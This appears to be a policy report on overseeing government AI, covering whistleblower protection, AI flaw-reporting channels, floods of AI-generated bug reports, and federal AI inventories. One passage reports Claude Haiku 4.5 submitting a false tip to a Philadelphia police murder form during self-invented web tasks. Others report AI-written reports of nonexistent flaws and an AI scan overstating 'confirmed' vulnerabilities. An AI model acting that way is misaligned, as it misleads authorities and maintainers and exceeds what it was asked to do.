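Agency staff see many cases that no outsider does, and governments often rely on them to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. These policies typically allow an algorithm to advise on a decision as long as a person has some control over the outcome, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score. Green reviewed the research on how people use such tools and concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies may even do harm, because they make faulty algorithms look safe and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to junior staff. Green would instead require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and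 to win public approval before using it.

Green's argument is about catching errors one case at a time. Fire-alarm oversight needs less, since a caseworker who overlooks nine errors out of ten can still report the tenth. Blame is a bigger obstacle, because if she approved the other nine, reporting the tenth will draw attention to her own work.

Staff can't notice flaws in AI work they no longer check. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that Rojas wants AI agents to do the work and report back to staff, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks. Such monitoring is much less likely to catch an agent that misjudges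 a farmer's application than one that enters a system it shouldn't. Rojas is only one official, and Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection spoke in favour of keeping humans in the loop at the same event.

A recent disclosure gives an idea of what staff can see when they look, although nobody describes the data as produced by AI. In September 2026, an anonymous whistleblower at US Citizenship and Immigration Services alleged that staff had to search for "unlawful voters" using data that the agency's leaders knew was unreliable. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Padilla (2026), staff had a quota of 40 people a day, or about 12 minutes each, the training materials stated that the data included many US citizens, and leaders told officers who raised concerns to carry on. The whistleblower wrote to Padilla on September 8, two weeks after the work began. Citizens on the list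 could hardly have complained that quickly, since they probably didn't know they were on it.

### Protection for employees

Employees who speak up may have to wait years for help if their agency retaliates. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2026) examined 73 retaliation cases that the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) opened and closed between fiscal years 2018 and 2025. Thirty-nine took over three years to investigate. The inspector general upheld 11, and in all 11 the Secretary missed the 30-day legal deadline for deciding what to do. By May 2026 the Secretary had decided to act on five and had not decided on the other six. GAO warned that such delays could discourage others from coming forward.

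Some officials can also no longer take complaints of retaliation to an independent investigator. Federal law protects many civil servants from retaliation, and the Office of Special Counsel, a separate agency, investigates their complaints. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* explains that the law leaves out posts of a "policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". A rule from February 2026 moves more career staff into this category, 50,000 of them according to the National Law Review. Retaliation against them is still forbidden, but their own agencies will enforce the ban, according to the government's personnel office (OPM, 2026). An official in one of these posts who reports a fault in her agency's AI may therefore have to ask that agency to protect her. People in policy posts are also among the most likely to know why an agency chose a system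 and which warnings it ignored.

Contractors' staff have separate protection. The Small Business Administration's summary *Whistleblower Protection Laws* says that they can report what they reasonably believe is evidence of a broken law or rule, gross mismanagement, gross waste or abuse of authority in connection with a federal contract. These categories may exclude many AI flaws. For example, an engineer who finds that a model ignores handwritten notes may struggle to argue that the defect amounts to gross mismanagement.

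The engineer's protection also depends on whom she tells. For defence contractors, PolicyRisk lists permitted recipients that include members of Congress, inspectors general, GAO, law enforcement officials and responsible managers at the company. It doesn't list public flaw databases, so an engineer who wants protection would be wise to write to Congress first. The protection doesn't extend to the intelligence community, and PolicyRisk's *Title 41, §4712* gives the same exception for civilian contracts.

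### When complaint offices shrink

People also need somewhere to send complaints. At DHS, the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties handled more than 3,000 complaints in fiscal year 2023, according to ProPublica. After reports that ICE had run face recognition searches on millions of Maryland drivers, the office investigated and got ICE to agree to new oversight. The office was also responsible for travellers' complaints about face recognition at airports.

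In March 2025 DHS sent layoff notices to everyone in its civil rights office and in two ombudsman's offices, one for immigration services and one for detention, a little more than 300 people in all (Government Executive, 2025). A DHS official said the offices had "obstructed immigration enforcement by adding bureaucratic hurdles". Advocacy groups sued, and in May 2025 the department said the offices would stay open with far fewer staff. According to Migrant Insider's *Not Our Job Anymore*, the whistleblower group Government Accountability Project reported that the civil rights office had stopped overseeing face recognition and that its staff had been ordered to abandon about 550 investigations.

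The timeline in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* cites court records from March 2026 that put DHS's civil rights office at about 40 people, down from 147 in January 2025, and its detention ombudsman's office at five, down from 118. In May 2026 HuffPost reported that DHS was closing the ombudsman's office, although the law that created it remains in force. Education Week (2025) reported that an appeals court had allowed another department, Education, to fire nearly half of its civil rights enforcement staff.

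The DHS civil rights office now accepts complaints only in English and through an online portal. It previously supported 10 other languages and several ways of submitting a complaint. The evidence from New York and the Postal Service suggests that these limits will silence some groups much more than others. The office also directly investigated only 3% of complaints, compared with 20% in the past, so people have less reason to file one. If complaints about the department's AI now fall, a legislator shouldn't conclude that the AI has improved.

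## How do AI flaw reports travel, and can recipients cope with them?

Reports of AI flaws usually go to the developer, who may fix the flaw without telling anyone else. Researchers have proposed ways to send reports beyond the developer, and the US government has opened channels of its own, but none of these leads to a legislature. AI also now makes reports so easy to write that they can arrive faster than recipients can check them.

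### Rules, protection and a clearing house

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that flaw reporting for general-purpose AI is far behind flaw reporting in software security. They propose a standard report with rules for testers, disclosure programmes that protect researchers from lawsuits, and better ways to pass a report to everyone it affects.

The standard report would identify the system, give the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that if the flaw is a bad output, the reporter should also state how often it appears in response to relevant prompts. This would make it harder to present one terrible answer out of 10,000 as typical, although the reporter would still choose which prompts count as relevant.

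A researcher has to run a model many times to measure how often a flaw appears, and this may break the developer's terms of service. Longpre and Appel point out that such terms can prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". They want developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against a researcher unless there is evidence that she broke the developer's rules for testing.

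A safe harbour binds only the developer that offers it, so a researcher who tests a chatbot on an agency's website may need a promise from the agency too. A developer also can't make it legal to possess certain evidence, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. A developer's safe harbour does little for agency staff, who mostly fear their own employer.

Developers would also have to accept more kinds of report. Many run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, but often only security flaws. A bounty programme might therefore turn away a report that a model wrongly rejects rural claimants twice as often as urban ones, because that isn't a security flaw. Longpre and Appel would also include safety and trustworthiness problems.

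The third proposal deals with flaws that several models share. Lauren McIlvenny, a security specialist quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, says that people often report a flaw to a single vendor without checking whether other products have it too. A Disclosure Coordination Center would receive each report and pass it to the affected developers, app makers, hosting services and government agencies. The public would hear after a delay that gives developers time to fix the flaw.

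Legislators would presumably learn of a flaw when the public does. Delaying disclosure makes sense for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit once they knew about it. It makes much less sense when a model loses pages from benefit claims, because nobody is waiting to exploit that flaw and claimants lose money in the meantime.

### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI puts part of this plan into practice. It is an open-source online form that can send one report to many recipients.

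Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems before building their own. Only three let people report anonymously, while nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations. OpenAI's form for security researchers has seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a non-profit's catalogue of attacks on AI, has 53. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. There was little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models could have the same flaw.

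Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They included 14 academics, nine people from AI developers and one from the cybersecurity agency CISA, but nobody from a legislature, GAO or an inspector general's office. People who file reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted a lot of detail. As a compromise, FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and shows the extra ones only when they are relevant.

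The form has eight steps. The first asks three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone malicious could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the reporter can't continue in the normal way and is directed to specialised authorities. The answers to the other two questions sort reports into four types.

| | Someone malicious could use it | No malicious use |
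|---|---|---|
| Harm has occurred | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| No harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

In the second step, the reporter identifies the system and can leave contact details. The reporter also answers questions about the kind of harm, the evidence and how to reproduce the flaw. Reporters rate severity separately for individuals and for society, because academics in the consultation pointed out that a flaw can be minor for each person but serious overall, for example if a model underpaid 100,000 people by $3 a month.

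In the last step, the reporter can download the report or send it to any of dozens of recipients. If she has named a particular model, the software adds its developer and the relevant security bodies and databases to the list. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy of the reports, which protects reporters and gives attackers less to steal, but also leaves a legislator's staff with no single archive to search.

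The form has a more serious gap for anyone overseeing government because it collects little information about deployers. When Longpre and colleagues compared what existing forms collect, they put the organisations that created a system and those that deployed it in one category. Their sample FLARE-AI report has fields for the model, its version and the developer's product, but none for an organisation that uses it. A claimant could name the agency in her description, but software couldn't reliably sort reports by agency. The developers in the consultation asked for the model's version, how the user accessed it and the user's location, which they need for repairs.

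The recipients named in the paper are AI developers, security bodies such as CISA and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon, and incident databases. They do not include GAO, any legislature or any inspector general. Longpre and colleagues describe FLARE-AI as a tool for coordination, not for reporting to regulators, although some recipients can forward reports to the authorities. Adding GAO to the list would be easy because the code is open, but it would be harder to find people at GAO to read the reports.

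It is too early to tell whether FLARE-AI works. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, and the designers fixed the parts that confused them. But there are no published figures yet on whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs, and tests with experienced researchers are a poor guide to how well a rejected claimant could use it.

### The US government's own channels

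Federal agencies have accepted reports of security vulnerabilities for years. In September 2020, CISA (2020) ordered civilian agencies to publish a policy for public reports of vulnerabilities in their internet-accessible systems. Agencies had 180 days to comply, and each policy had to list the systems it covered, the tests it allowed and the way to submit a report, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Agencies also had to promise not to recommend or pursue legal action, according to HackerOne's *CISA Binding Operational Directive 20-01*. The government therefore already offers security researchers much the same protection that the 2025 proposals would have AI developers offer.

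A similar scheme for defence contractors received 944 reports from 247 researchers in its first nine months, and 39% were actionable, according to the *VDP 2021 Annual Report* from the Pentagon's cyber crime centre (DC3). That is a good rate for reports from strangers. The civilian agencies' scheme probably covers an AI chatbot on a public website that leaks personal data, but probably not an internal model that leaves doctors' notes out of its summaries, because that model isn't on the internet and the omission isn't a security problem.

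A Pentagon test of AI for military medicine did cover such mistakes. Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three language models on two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, ran the exercise. The participants found over 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases", about four each, according to Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025).

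This was a sensible test, because clinicians can spot a dangerous summary that a security researcher would miss, and they tested the models before any patient depended on them. Officials called the exercise crowdsourced, but the testers came from the military health system. It was closer to a patrol than to a fire alarm, because the Pentagon chose the systems, the time and the testers. The figure of 800 counts "potential" findings, so it doesn't show how many were real or serious. An earlier exercise in spring 2024 offered a financial bounty, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

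The newest channel comes from the White House budget office. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to set up a process for their own users of large language models to report outputs that violate two principles: models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they should be ideologically neutral. A caseworker could reasonably argue that a summary with missing evidence violates the first principle. She could not use this process to report a fraud-scoring system that isn't a language model, and the memo doesn't bind national security systems.

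Vendors must also give users a way to send feedback on such outputs, but a general inbox is enough. Agencies often buy models through resellers, so the inbox may belong to a company that can't change the model. OMB acknowledges that what resellers can do depends on the developer's cooperation. The memo still gives these reports some force, because agencies should write contracts that they can end if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. It does not require anyone to pass the reports to Congress, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

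A claimant who thinks AI wrongly rejected her claim can't report it through any of these channels. The 2020 directive lets her report only security flaws, the Pentagon invited its own clinicians, and the memo's reporting process is for agency users.

### When reports arrive too fast

If Congress opened a channel for claimants and everyone else, the channel might have the same problem as curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. The curl project began paying for reports of security flaws in April 2019. During 2025 its small team received more and more machine-written reports, many of them about flaws that didn't exist.

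Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, tried several remedies, according to the free-software news site LWN. He added a question about AI use to the submission form, but reporters soon stopped answering it honestly. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. He then announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) that the payments would stop at the end of January.

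In March 2026 curl returned to the HackerOne platform and found that junk reports had almost disappeared. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that the team confirmed 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI reports became common. Of the rest, a larger share than before described ordinary bugs. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

Ending the payments may have put off people who hoped for easy money. But it can't be the whole explanation, because developers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. Better AI tools were probably the main cause.

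By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The team has to verify each claim and judge its importance, and for a real vulnerability they must also write a patch and an advisory. In *The pressure*, Stenberg writes that he was working more than ever before, when his usual week was already at least 50 hours, and that his wife had raised concerns about it for the first time. Yet every vulnerability found in curl in the last few years was of low or medium severity, which the team could learn only by checking each one.

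Confident reports can still be wrong. In May 2026 the curl team received a scan by Mythos, an Anthropic model, that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The team spent several hours reviewing them and accepted one, of low severity. Newer models may judge better, but the curl reviewers knew the software well, an advantage that a legislator's staff would lack.

Delays can grow very suddenly when a team is close to its limit. Suppose one reviewer can check six reports a day on average. In the simplest queueing model, where reports arrive at random and the reviewer takes them in order, the average number of days until a reporter gets an answer is

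1 / (reports the reviewer can check per day − reports that arrive per day)

If three reports arrive per day, the average wait is a third of a day. At five it is one day, and at 5.9 it is ten days. If ten arrive, the backlog grows by four every working day, or about 1,000 a year, and the average wait keeps growing. A channel that works well in its first year could therefore collapse in its second if more reports arrive, even if the reports are just as good.

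### What police learned from burglar alarms

Police have had a similar problem for decades. Between 94% and 99% of American police responses to burglar alarms are to false activations, according to *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020). Most departments therefore give alarms low priority, which makes the true ones less useful. In Salt Lake City, police took 40 minutes on average to respond, long enough for a real burglar to leave.

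Many cities fine owners for repeated false alarms. Cobb County in Georgia went further and stopped responding to more than 3,000 homes. The overall share of false alarms has stayed above 90% despite such measures.

Salt Lake City had more success with a policy called verified response. Police come only after someone else, usually the owner or a private guard, has confirmed a break-in or an attempt, either in person or by camera. False alarms reported to the police fell from 9,439 in the year before the change to 898 in the year after. Blackstone and colleagues compared the city with similar ones that had kept the old system and estimated that burglaries fell by 26%. The estimate is based on one city because others lacked the data. Results elsewhere were uneven. In Aurora, Colorado, false alarms fell by only 8% in two years.

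The equivalent for AI would be reproducing a flaw before a legislator sees the report. Under verified response, the alarm's owner pays for the check, which seems fair when her own sensor is faulty. A claimant who complains about an agency's model didn't cause the fault and usually can't afford to investigate it. Requiring verification would mostly silence people like her unless a charity, a university or a public body did the checking.

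### A false tip in Philadelphia

AI can also send false reports without anyone intending it. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form saying it might have information about a case. When police later looked for the tip, they found it marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

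The filter worked in one sense, because no detective wasted time on the tip. But the tip was evidence of an AI incident involving a government body, and it sat in the site's records for 81 days. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only on October 7, when Anthropic told them. They might never have found out if Anthropic had not told them.

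Anyone who filters reports should therefore check a random sample of the rejects. If staff reread 200 rejected reports and find nothing of value, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of all the rejects were worth keeping. That may not be reassuring enough, since 1.5% of 10,000 rejected reports is 150 possible faults.

### What filters cost honest reporters

Recipients have four main ways to handle a flood of reports: triage, reproducibility checks, removing duplicates, and giving priority to reporters with a good record. All four save time, but they place some of the burden on honest reporters.

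Triage should take account of how likely a report is to be right, how much a fix would be worth and how long the check would take. A simple rule is to start with the highest

chance that the report is right × value of a fix / hours needed to check

The table applies this rule to three invented reports.

| Report | Chance it is right | Value of a fix | Hours to check | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
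| A chatbot gives an old office address | 90% | $5,000 | 1 | $4,500 |
| A model loses pages from scanned claims | 10% | $2 million | 20 | $10,000 |
| A fraud model is biased against one region | 40% | $1 million | 200 | $2,000 |

Staff should start with the report of lost pages, even though it is probably false. The report of bias comes last because it takes five weeks to check, and a busy office may never get to it. A recipient who follows the rule sensibly every day could still neglect statistical faults for years, and these are the faults individual claimants are least able to see.

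Recipients also have to estimate these numbers from what reporters tell them, and reporters exaggerate. LWN quotes a complaint that "every report is labeled critical". A report honestly labeled moderate then drops down the queue.

Reproducibility checks are better at catching exaggeration, but AI models don't always give the same answer twice. If a flaw appears in a share f of attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

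1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| How often the flaw appears | Chance of seeing it in 10 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |

A recipient who tries ten times will miss a flaw that appears 1% of the time in about nine cases out of ten, and may conclude that an honest reporter made it up. Yet a model with that flaw would mishandle 10,000 out of a million claims. This is a strong reason to include a flaw's frequency in reports, as the standard report does, and for recipients to make enough attempts to test that figure.

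A true report can also fail the check because the developer has quietly changed the model since. Longpre and colleagues note that users of online services often can't see which version they have. The check works best for software like curl, which anyone can download. Stenberg finds that AI has made it easy for reporters to supply a working demonstration, which used to be difficult. A claimant can't supply one for a model that runs only inside an agency.

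Removing duplicates saves work when hundreds of people report the same flaw. Exact matching is no longer enough, because AI can describe one flaw in many ways. Security researchers told the FLARE-AI team that reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested grouping reports by meaning. But reports that sound similar can describe different flaws. For example, two people may report that a model misreads dates, one because it confuses days with months and the other because it can't read handwriting. If staff merge the two reports and the developer fixes only the first problem, they will wrongly tell the second person that her flaw is fixed.

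Staff should link duplicate reports and keep them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg used how quickly duplicates arrive to estimate how long faults in New York go unreported, so an office that deletes duplicates loses its best evidence about who does not report problems.

Filtering by reputation takes the least work, because staff can sort reports by author before reading them. But a bad reputation doesn't last if people can open new accounts, as curl's banned reporters could. Recipients therefore have to treat every newcomer with some of the suspicion that a known offender deserves. Professional researchers can tolerate this, because they can build up a record over a few months. But a claimant may file only one report in her life, and an agency employee who fears retaliation may have to use a new name each time, so they may never build up a record.

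FLARE-AI makes contact details optional but encourages people to give them, since it is hard to ask an anonymous reporter follow-up questions. Recipients who rank reports by the reporter's reputation could also reserve a share of their time, say a fifth, for randomly chosen reports from newcomers. They would waste some of that time on junk, but first-time reporters would have a chance of being read.

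## Can a flaw in a model be traced to an agency that uses it?

A report that gets through these filters may still name only a commercial model. If a researcher proves that a popular model invents citations, a legislator needs to know which agencies use the model and whether the flaw does any harm there. Public records show which models some agencies use, but they rarely show whether a flaw does harm at those agencies.

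### One flaw in three agencies

Several things can stop a flaw in a model from causing errors at an agency that uses it. The agency may run a different version from the one the researcher tested. Its settings may limit the model to an approved list of sources. It may have connected the model to its own library of regulations, so that the model can look up a regulation instead of inventing one. Staff may also check every citation, though it is possible that they check none.

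The purpose of the work matters too. If three agencies each produced 50,000 documents a year with the same model, and 2% of each agency's documents contained an invented citation, each agency would have 1,000 flawed documents a year.

| Use | Flawed documents that staff miss | Harm in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reading lists for the agency's own researchers | None, because anyone who looks for the source finds that it doesn't exist | About 33 hours of wasted searching, at two minutes each |
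| Letters explaining why the agency rejected a claim | 100, if staff catch 90% | $200,000, if each case costs $2,000 to reopen |
| Treatment summaries for hospital doctors | 50, if doctors catch 95% | One injured patient, if one missed error in 50 leads to the wrong treatment |

The doctors catch more errors than the benefits staff, but the doctors' case is the only one in which somebody gets hurt. The researcher's report would be the same for all three cases.

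An agency can also make mistakes when the model is sound. If staff load last year's benefit rules into the system, the model will accurately cite rules that no longer apply. The developer could test the model, find nothing wrong and rightly close the report. A claimant who receives a letter citing the old rules can't tell whether the model or the agency is at fault.

The public files now contain less information about human review. According to Das and colleagues, the 2024 AI use case inventory included a question on whether the AI could act without direct human involvement, and more than 60% of the answers were no. The 2025 inventory no longer includes that question.

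### Duties for high-impact AI

The main rules come from OMB's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). AI is high-impact only if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects rights, safety or access to services. AI can meet this test even when a person makes the final decision. The memo presumes that some uses are high-impact, such as medical diagnosis and the detection of benefit fraud, but an official can determine in writing that a particular use is not.

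The hospital summaries would almost certainly count as high-impact, and the reading lists would not. The rejection letters are harder to classify, because the agency could argue that the model only explains decisions that staff already made. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution calls the "principal basis" test "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told the same outlet that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision.

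Agencies have seven duties for high-impact AI. They must test the system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight, offer appeals and invite feedback.

The impact assessment covers the purpose of the AI, the quality of its data, its costs and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. This document would greatly help a legislator judge whether a flaw matters in a particular use, but the memo doesn't require agencies to publish it.

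Many agencies can't see inside the commercial models they buy. The memo tells them to test such a model by sending it questions and observing the answers, much as an outside researcher would. Agency staff could therefore run a researcher's test on their own version, with their own settings and data. They also have to monitor the deployed system for changes, which should include the developer's updates.

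People affected by a decision must, "when appropriate", have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies can use an existing appeals process for this.

The feedback duty comes closest to giving claimants a federal channel for flaw reports. Where appropriate, agencies must let users and the public comment on a high-impact use, and must take the comments into account. But each agency can choose how to collect comments, and the memo's suggestions range from holding public hearings to watching people try the system. The agency has no duty to pass the comments to Congress. The memo also creates no rights for the public, so a claimant would struggle to enforce any of these duties in court.

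Intelligence agencies are exempt from all seven, and the memo doesn't cover AI in national security systems. Pilots are exempt too if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer has approved them.

The chief AI officer can also waive a duty for a particular system, after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must tell OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that the waiver is still valid. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to publish a summary of each waiver and its justification by April 3, 2026. If the use is secret, agencies publish only numbers.

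### Who met the deadline?

April 3, 2026 was also the deadline for agencies to carry out the seven duties or stop using the AI. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the deadline and reported what it found in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had filled in the compliance questions for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had moved four others back to development or retired them. The Labor Department reported full compliance, although it listed only one high-impact use. NASA said its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed it had not finished the independent review and was still developing the monitoring. Five departments, including Justice and DHS, neither answered nor posted an update.

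Waivers were rare. The Energy Department had one for a document search tool at Los Alamos, but it had labelled the tool as not high-impact, so the tool shouldn't have needed a waiver. The department also relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact, which freed them from all seven duties. Relabelling is thus easier than a waiver for an agency that finds the duties inconvenient. Some relabelling is surely correct, since an office assistant may not decide anything important, but a legislator can't tell from a changed label whether anyone looked closely at the system.

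DHS posted its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a tool for checking travellers' identities without giving a reason, and had deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. ICE had moved a licence plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to a pilot and deleted its safeguard answers, all of which had read "in-progress". When DHS decides that a system is less risky, "the file gets thinner", said Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group.

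The update also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025. The January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. An interpreter who noticed mistranslations and checked that list would have concluded that the tool couldn't be responsible.

DHS also retired four uses, including ICE's "Hurricane Score", which rated how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases continued. The deadline may have prompted this, in which case the memo did some good. But DHS had used the score since 2019 and did not answer FedScoop's questions, so the reason is unclear.

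### How reliable are the inventories?

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined about 1,200 current and planned uses at 20 agencies and found that 15 of the 20 agencies' AI inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. Some didn't give the stage of development, and two listed systems that turned out not to be AI. GAO recommended that the 15 agencies correct them. DHS responded with its 2023 inventory, but GAO found that gaps remained. GAO's 2024 status notes still listed the recommendation as open at eight or more departments.

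A later review, GAO (2026), found that the Small Business Administration had published no AI inventory until March 2026. Its officials couldn't determine why, blaming missing documentation and staff turnover. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the new inventory lists seven uses, all in early development. Yet the agency had an internal list of 21 uses in 2024 and had begun using machine learning to detect fraud in pandemic loans in 2021, according to FedScoop. A business owner whom that tool wrongly flagged could not have found it in any public inventory.

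GAO mainly checked whether agencies had filled in the forms correctly. In a study published in November 2026, Das and colleagues examined what happens to the answers over time. They tried to follow individual uses through the 2023, 2024 and 2025 releases, which contain 6,454 entries in all.

Linking entries across years was difficult because they have no persistent identifiers. The 2024 file has none, and 704 entries in the 2025 file lack one. OMB's 2025 guidance lets agencies delete the identifiers from their public files. Das and colleagues first linked entries with matching identifiers or titles. For the rest, software scored the similarity of titles, descriptions and offices and proposed the best pairs, and a researcher checked the promising ones. The team accepted a match between "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90", for example, but rejected one between a climate assessment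 tool and an asset assessment tool. They linked 1,332 uses between 2024 and 2025, about 62% of the 2024 list. Some of the remaining 2024 uses may have ended, and others may have continued under a new name.

In 2024, agencies had labeled 272 of the linked uses rights-impacting or safety-impacting, the labels that "high-impact" later replaced. In 2025, they did not classify 44 of these as high-impact. They had presumed 16 of the 44 to be high-impact and then decided that they weren't, which required a written reason. They moved the other 28 straight to "not high-impact", which required no reason, and gave none for 18 of them. The written reasons were often useless; the Justice Department used the same sentence 32 times.

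The count of 44 uses may understate the change. OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) counts 351 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses, so 79 of them had no match in 2025. If all 79 continued and kept a high-impact label, about 13% of the original group left the top category. If none did, 35% left it or disappeared from the list.

Similar systems can also get different labels. The 2025 inventory has two entries for PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. One Justice Department office labels it high-impact and another does not.

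Das and colleagues looked at four questions that agencies had to answer about the same AI uses in both 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department supplied 89% of the answers added in 2025, and the VA accounted for 84% of those that disappeared. A legislator who saw only the government-wide totals might think that agencies in general had become more open or more secretive.

In 2024, for example, the VA disclosed that its Care Assessment Needs Score used patients' race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status. The 2025 entry leaves that answer blank, though nothing indicates that the system changed. Someone with evidence that such scores treat racial groups unfairly would have found a likely example in the 2024 file but missed it in the 2025 file.

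### Office software in bulk

Agencies report much of their ordinary commercial AI only in aggregate. For 2025, OMB listed 20 common tasks, such as writing first drafts, summarising long reports and generating code. An agency can report its use of AI for each task once, no matter how many offices use it that way. Any high-impact use still needs its own entry.

These answers are in a separate file, where 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, according to Das and colleagues. The file has no questions about data or oversight. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) is typical of the detail available. It states that the commission uses "M365 Copilot" to generate first drafts and has between 1 and 100 licences or users, but it doesn't name the underlying model or the kinds of document that staff draft.

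OMB has a reasonable case for this arrangement, since thousands of entries about email sorting would make the important ones hard to find. But models are likely to invent citations when drafting and summarising. The danger depends on how the agency uses the draft, which nobody outside the agency can see.

### From a model to the agencies that use it

Journalists had to trace a model through these files in February 2026 to learn which agencies had Anthropic's technology. President Trump had ordered agencies on February 27 to stop using it, following a dispute over military uses. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) used public reports to name four besides the Pentagon: the health and energy departments, NASA and the Office of Personnel Management.

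FedScoop then reviewed 20 agencies' 2025 disclosures. Roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, but FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* calls this "almost certainly an undercount". The table shows how much the disclosures would help someone trace a flaw reported in one version of Claude to an agency that uses it. The Customs entry comes from FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*.

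| Agency | What its inventory discloses | What a reporter could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | Two chatbots, one in a pilot and one planned, that use Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Whether the flawed version is the one listed |
| VA | A security tool from Andesite AI that uses "Claude Sonnet" through Amazon | That the agency uses this family of models, but not which version |
| Customs and Border Protection | Anthropic as one of several vendors for summaries and drafting | That Claude may have written a given summary |
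| Treasury | Nothing about Claude, although about 100 engineers used Anthropic's products for coding | Wrongly, that the department doesn't use it |

NASA's entries are more informative than the form requires. OMB's questions cover the vendor's name but not the model or its version, so a reader learns those only if an official mentions them.

Agencies often don't even name the vendor. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* found that agencies had filled in that field for only 115 of 445 high-impact uses, or 26%. Some of the blanks are presumably for systems that agencies built themselves, but those can also be built on a commercial model. Some of the 115 entries don't identify a vendor either. The FBI entered "AI Service Provider" for three licence plate readers, and ICE entered "Law Enforcement Sensitive (LES)" for several face recognition tools.

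Searches also miss systems because of spelling. Searching that field for "OpenAI" finds two tools at the Social Security Administration, one of which helps with disability cases, but misses a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which wrote "Open AI". A careful reporter would search for the developer, every product name and the common misspellings, and then for cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Palantir that supply Anthropic's models to agencies.

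A correct answer can also go out of date within weeks. The health department gave Claude to all its staff in December 2025 and cut off access after the president's order. On March 26 a court paused the order, and the government's purchasing agency restored Anthropic's products to its own platforms, according to GSA (2026). Agencies need to update their inventories only once a year, although OMB encourages more frequent updates.

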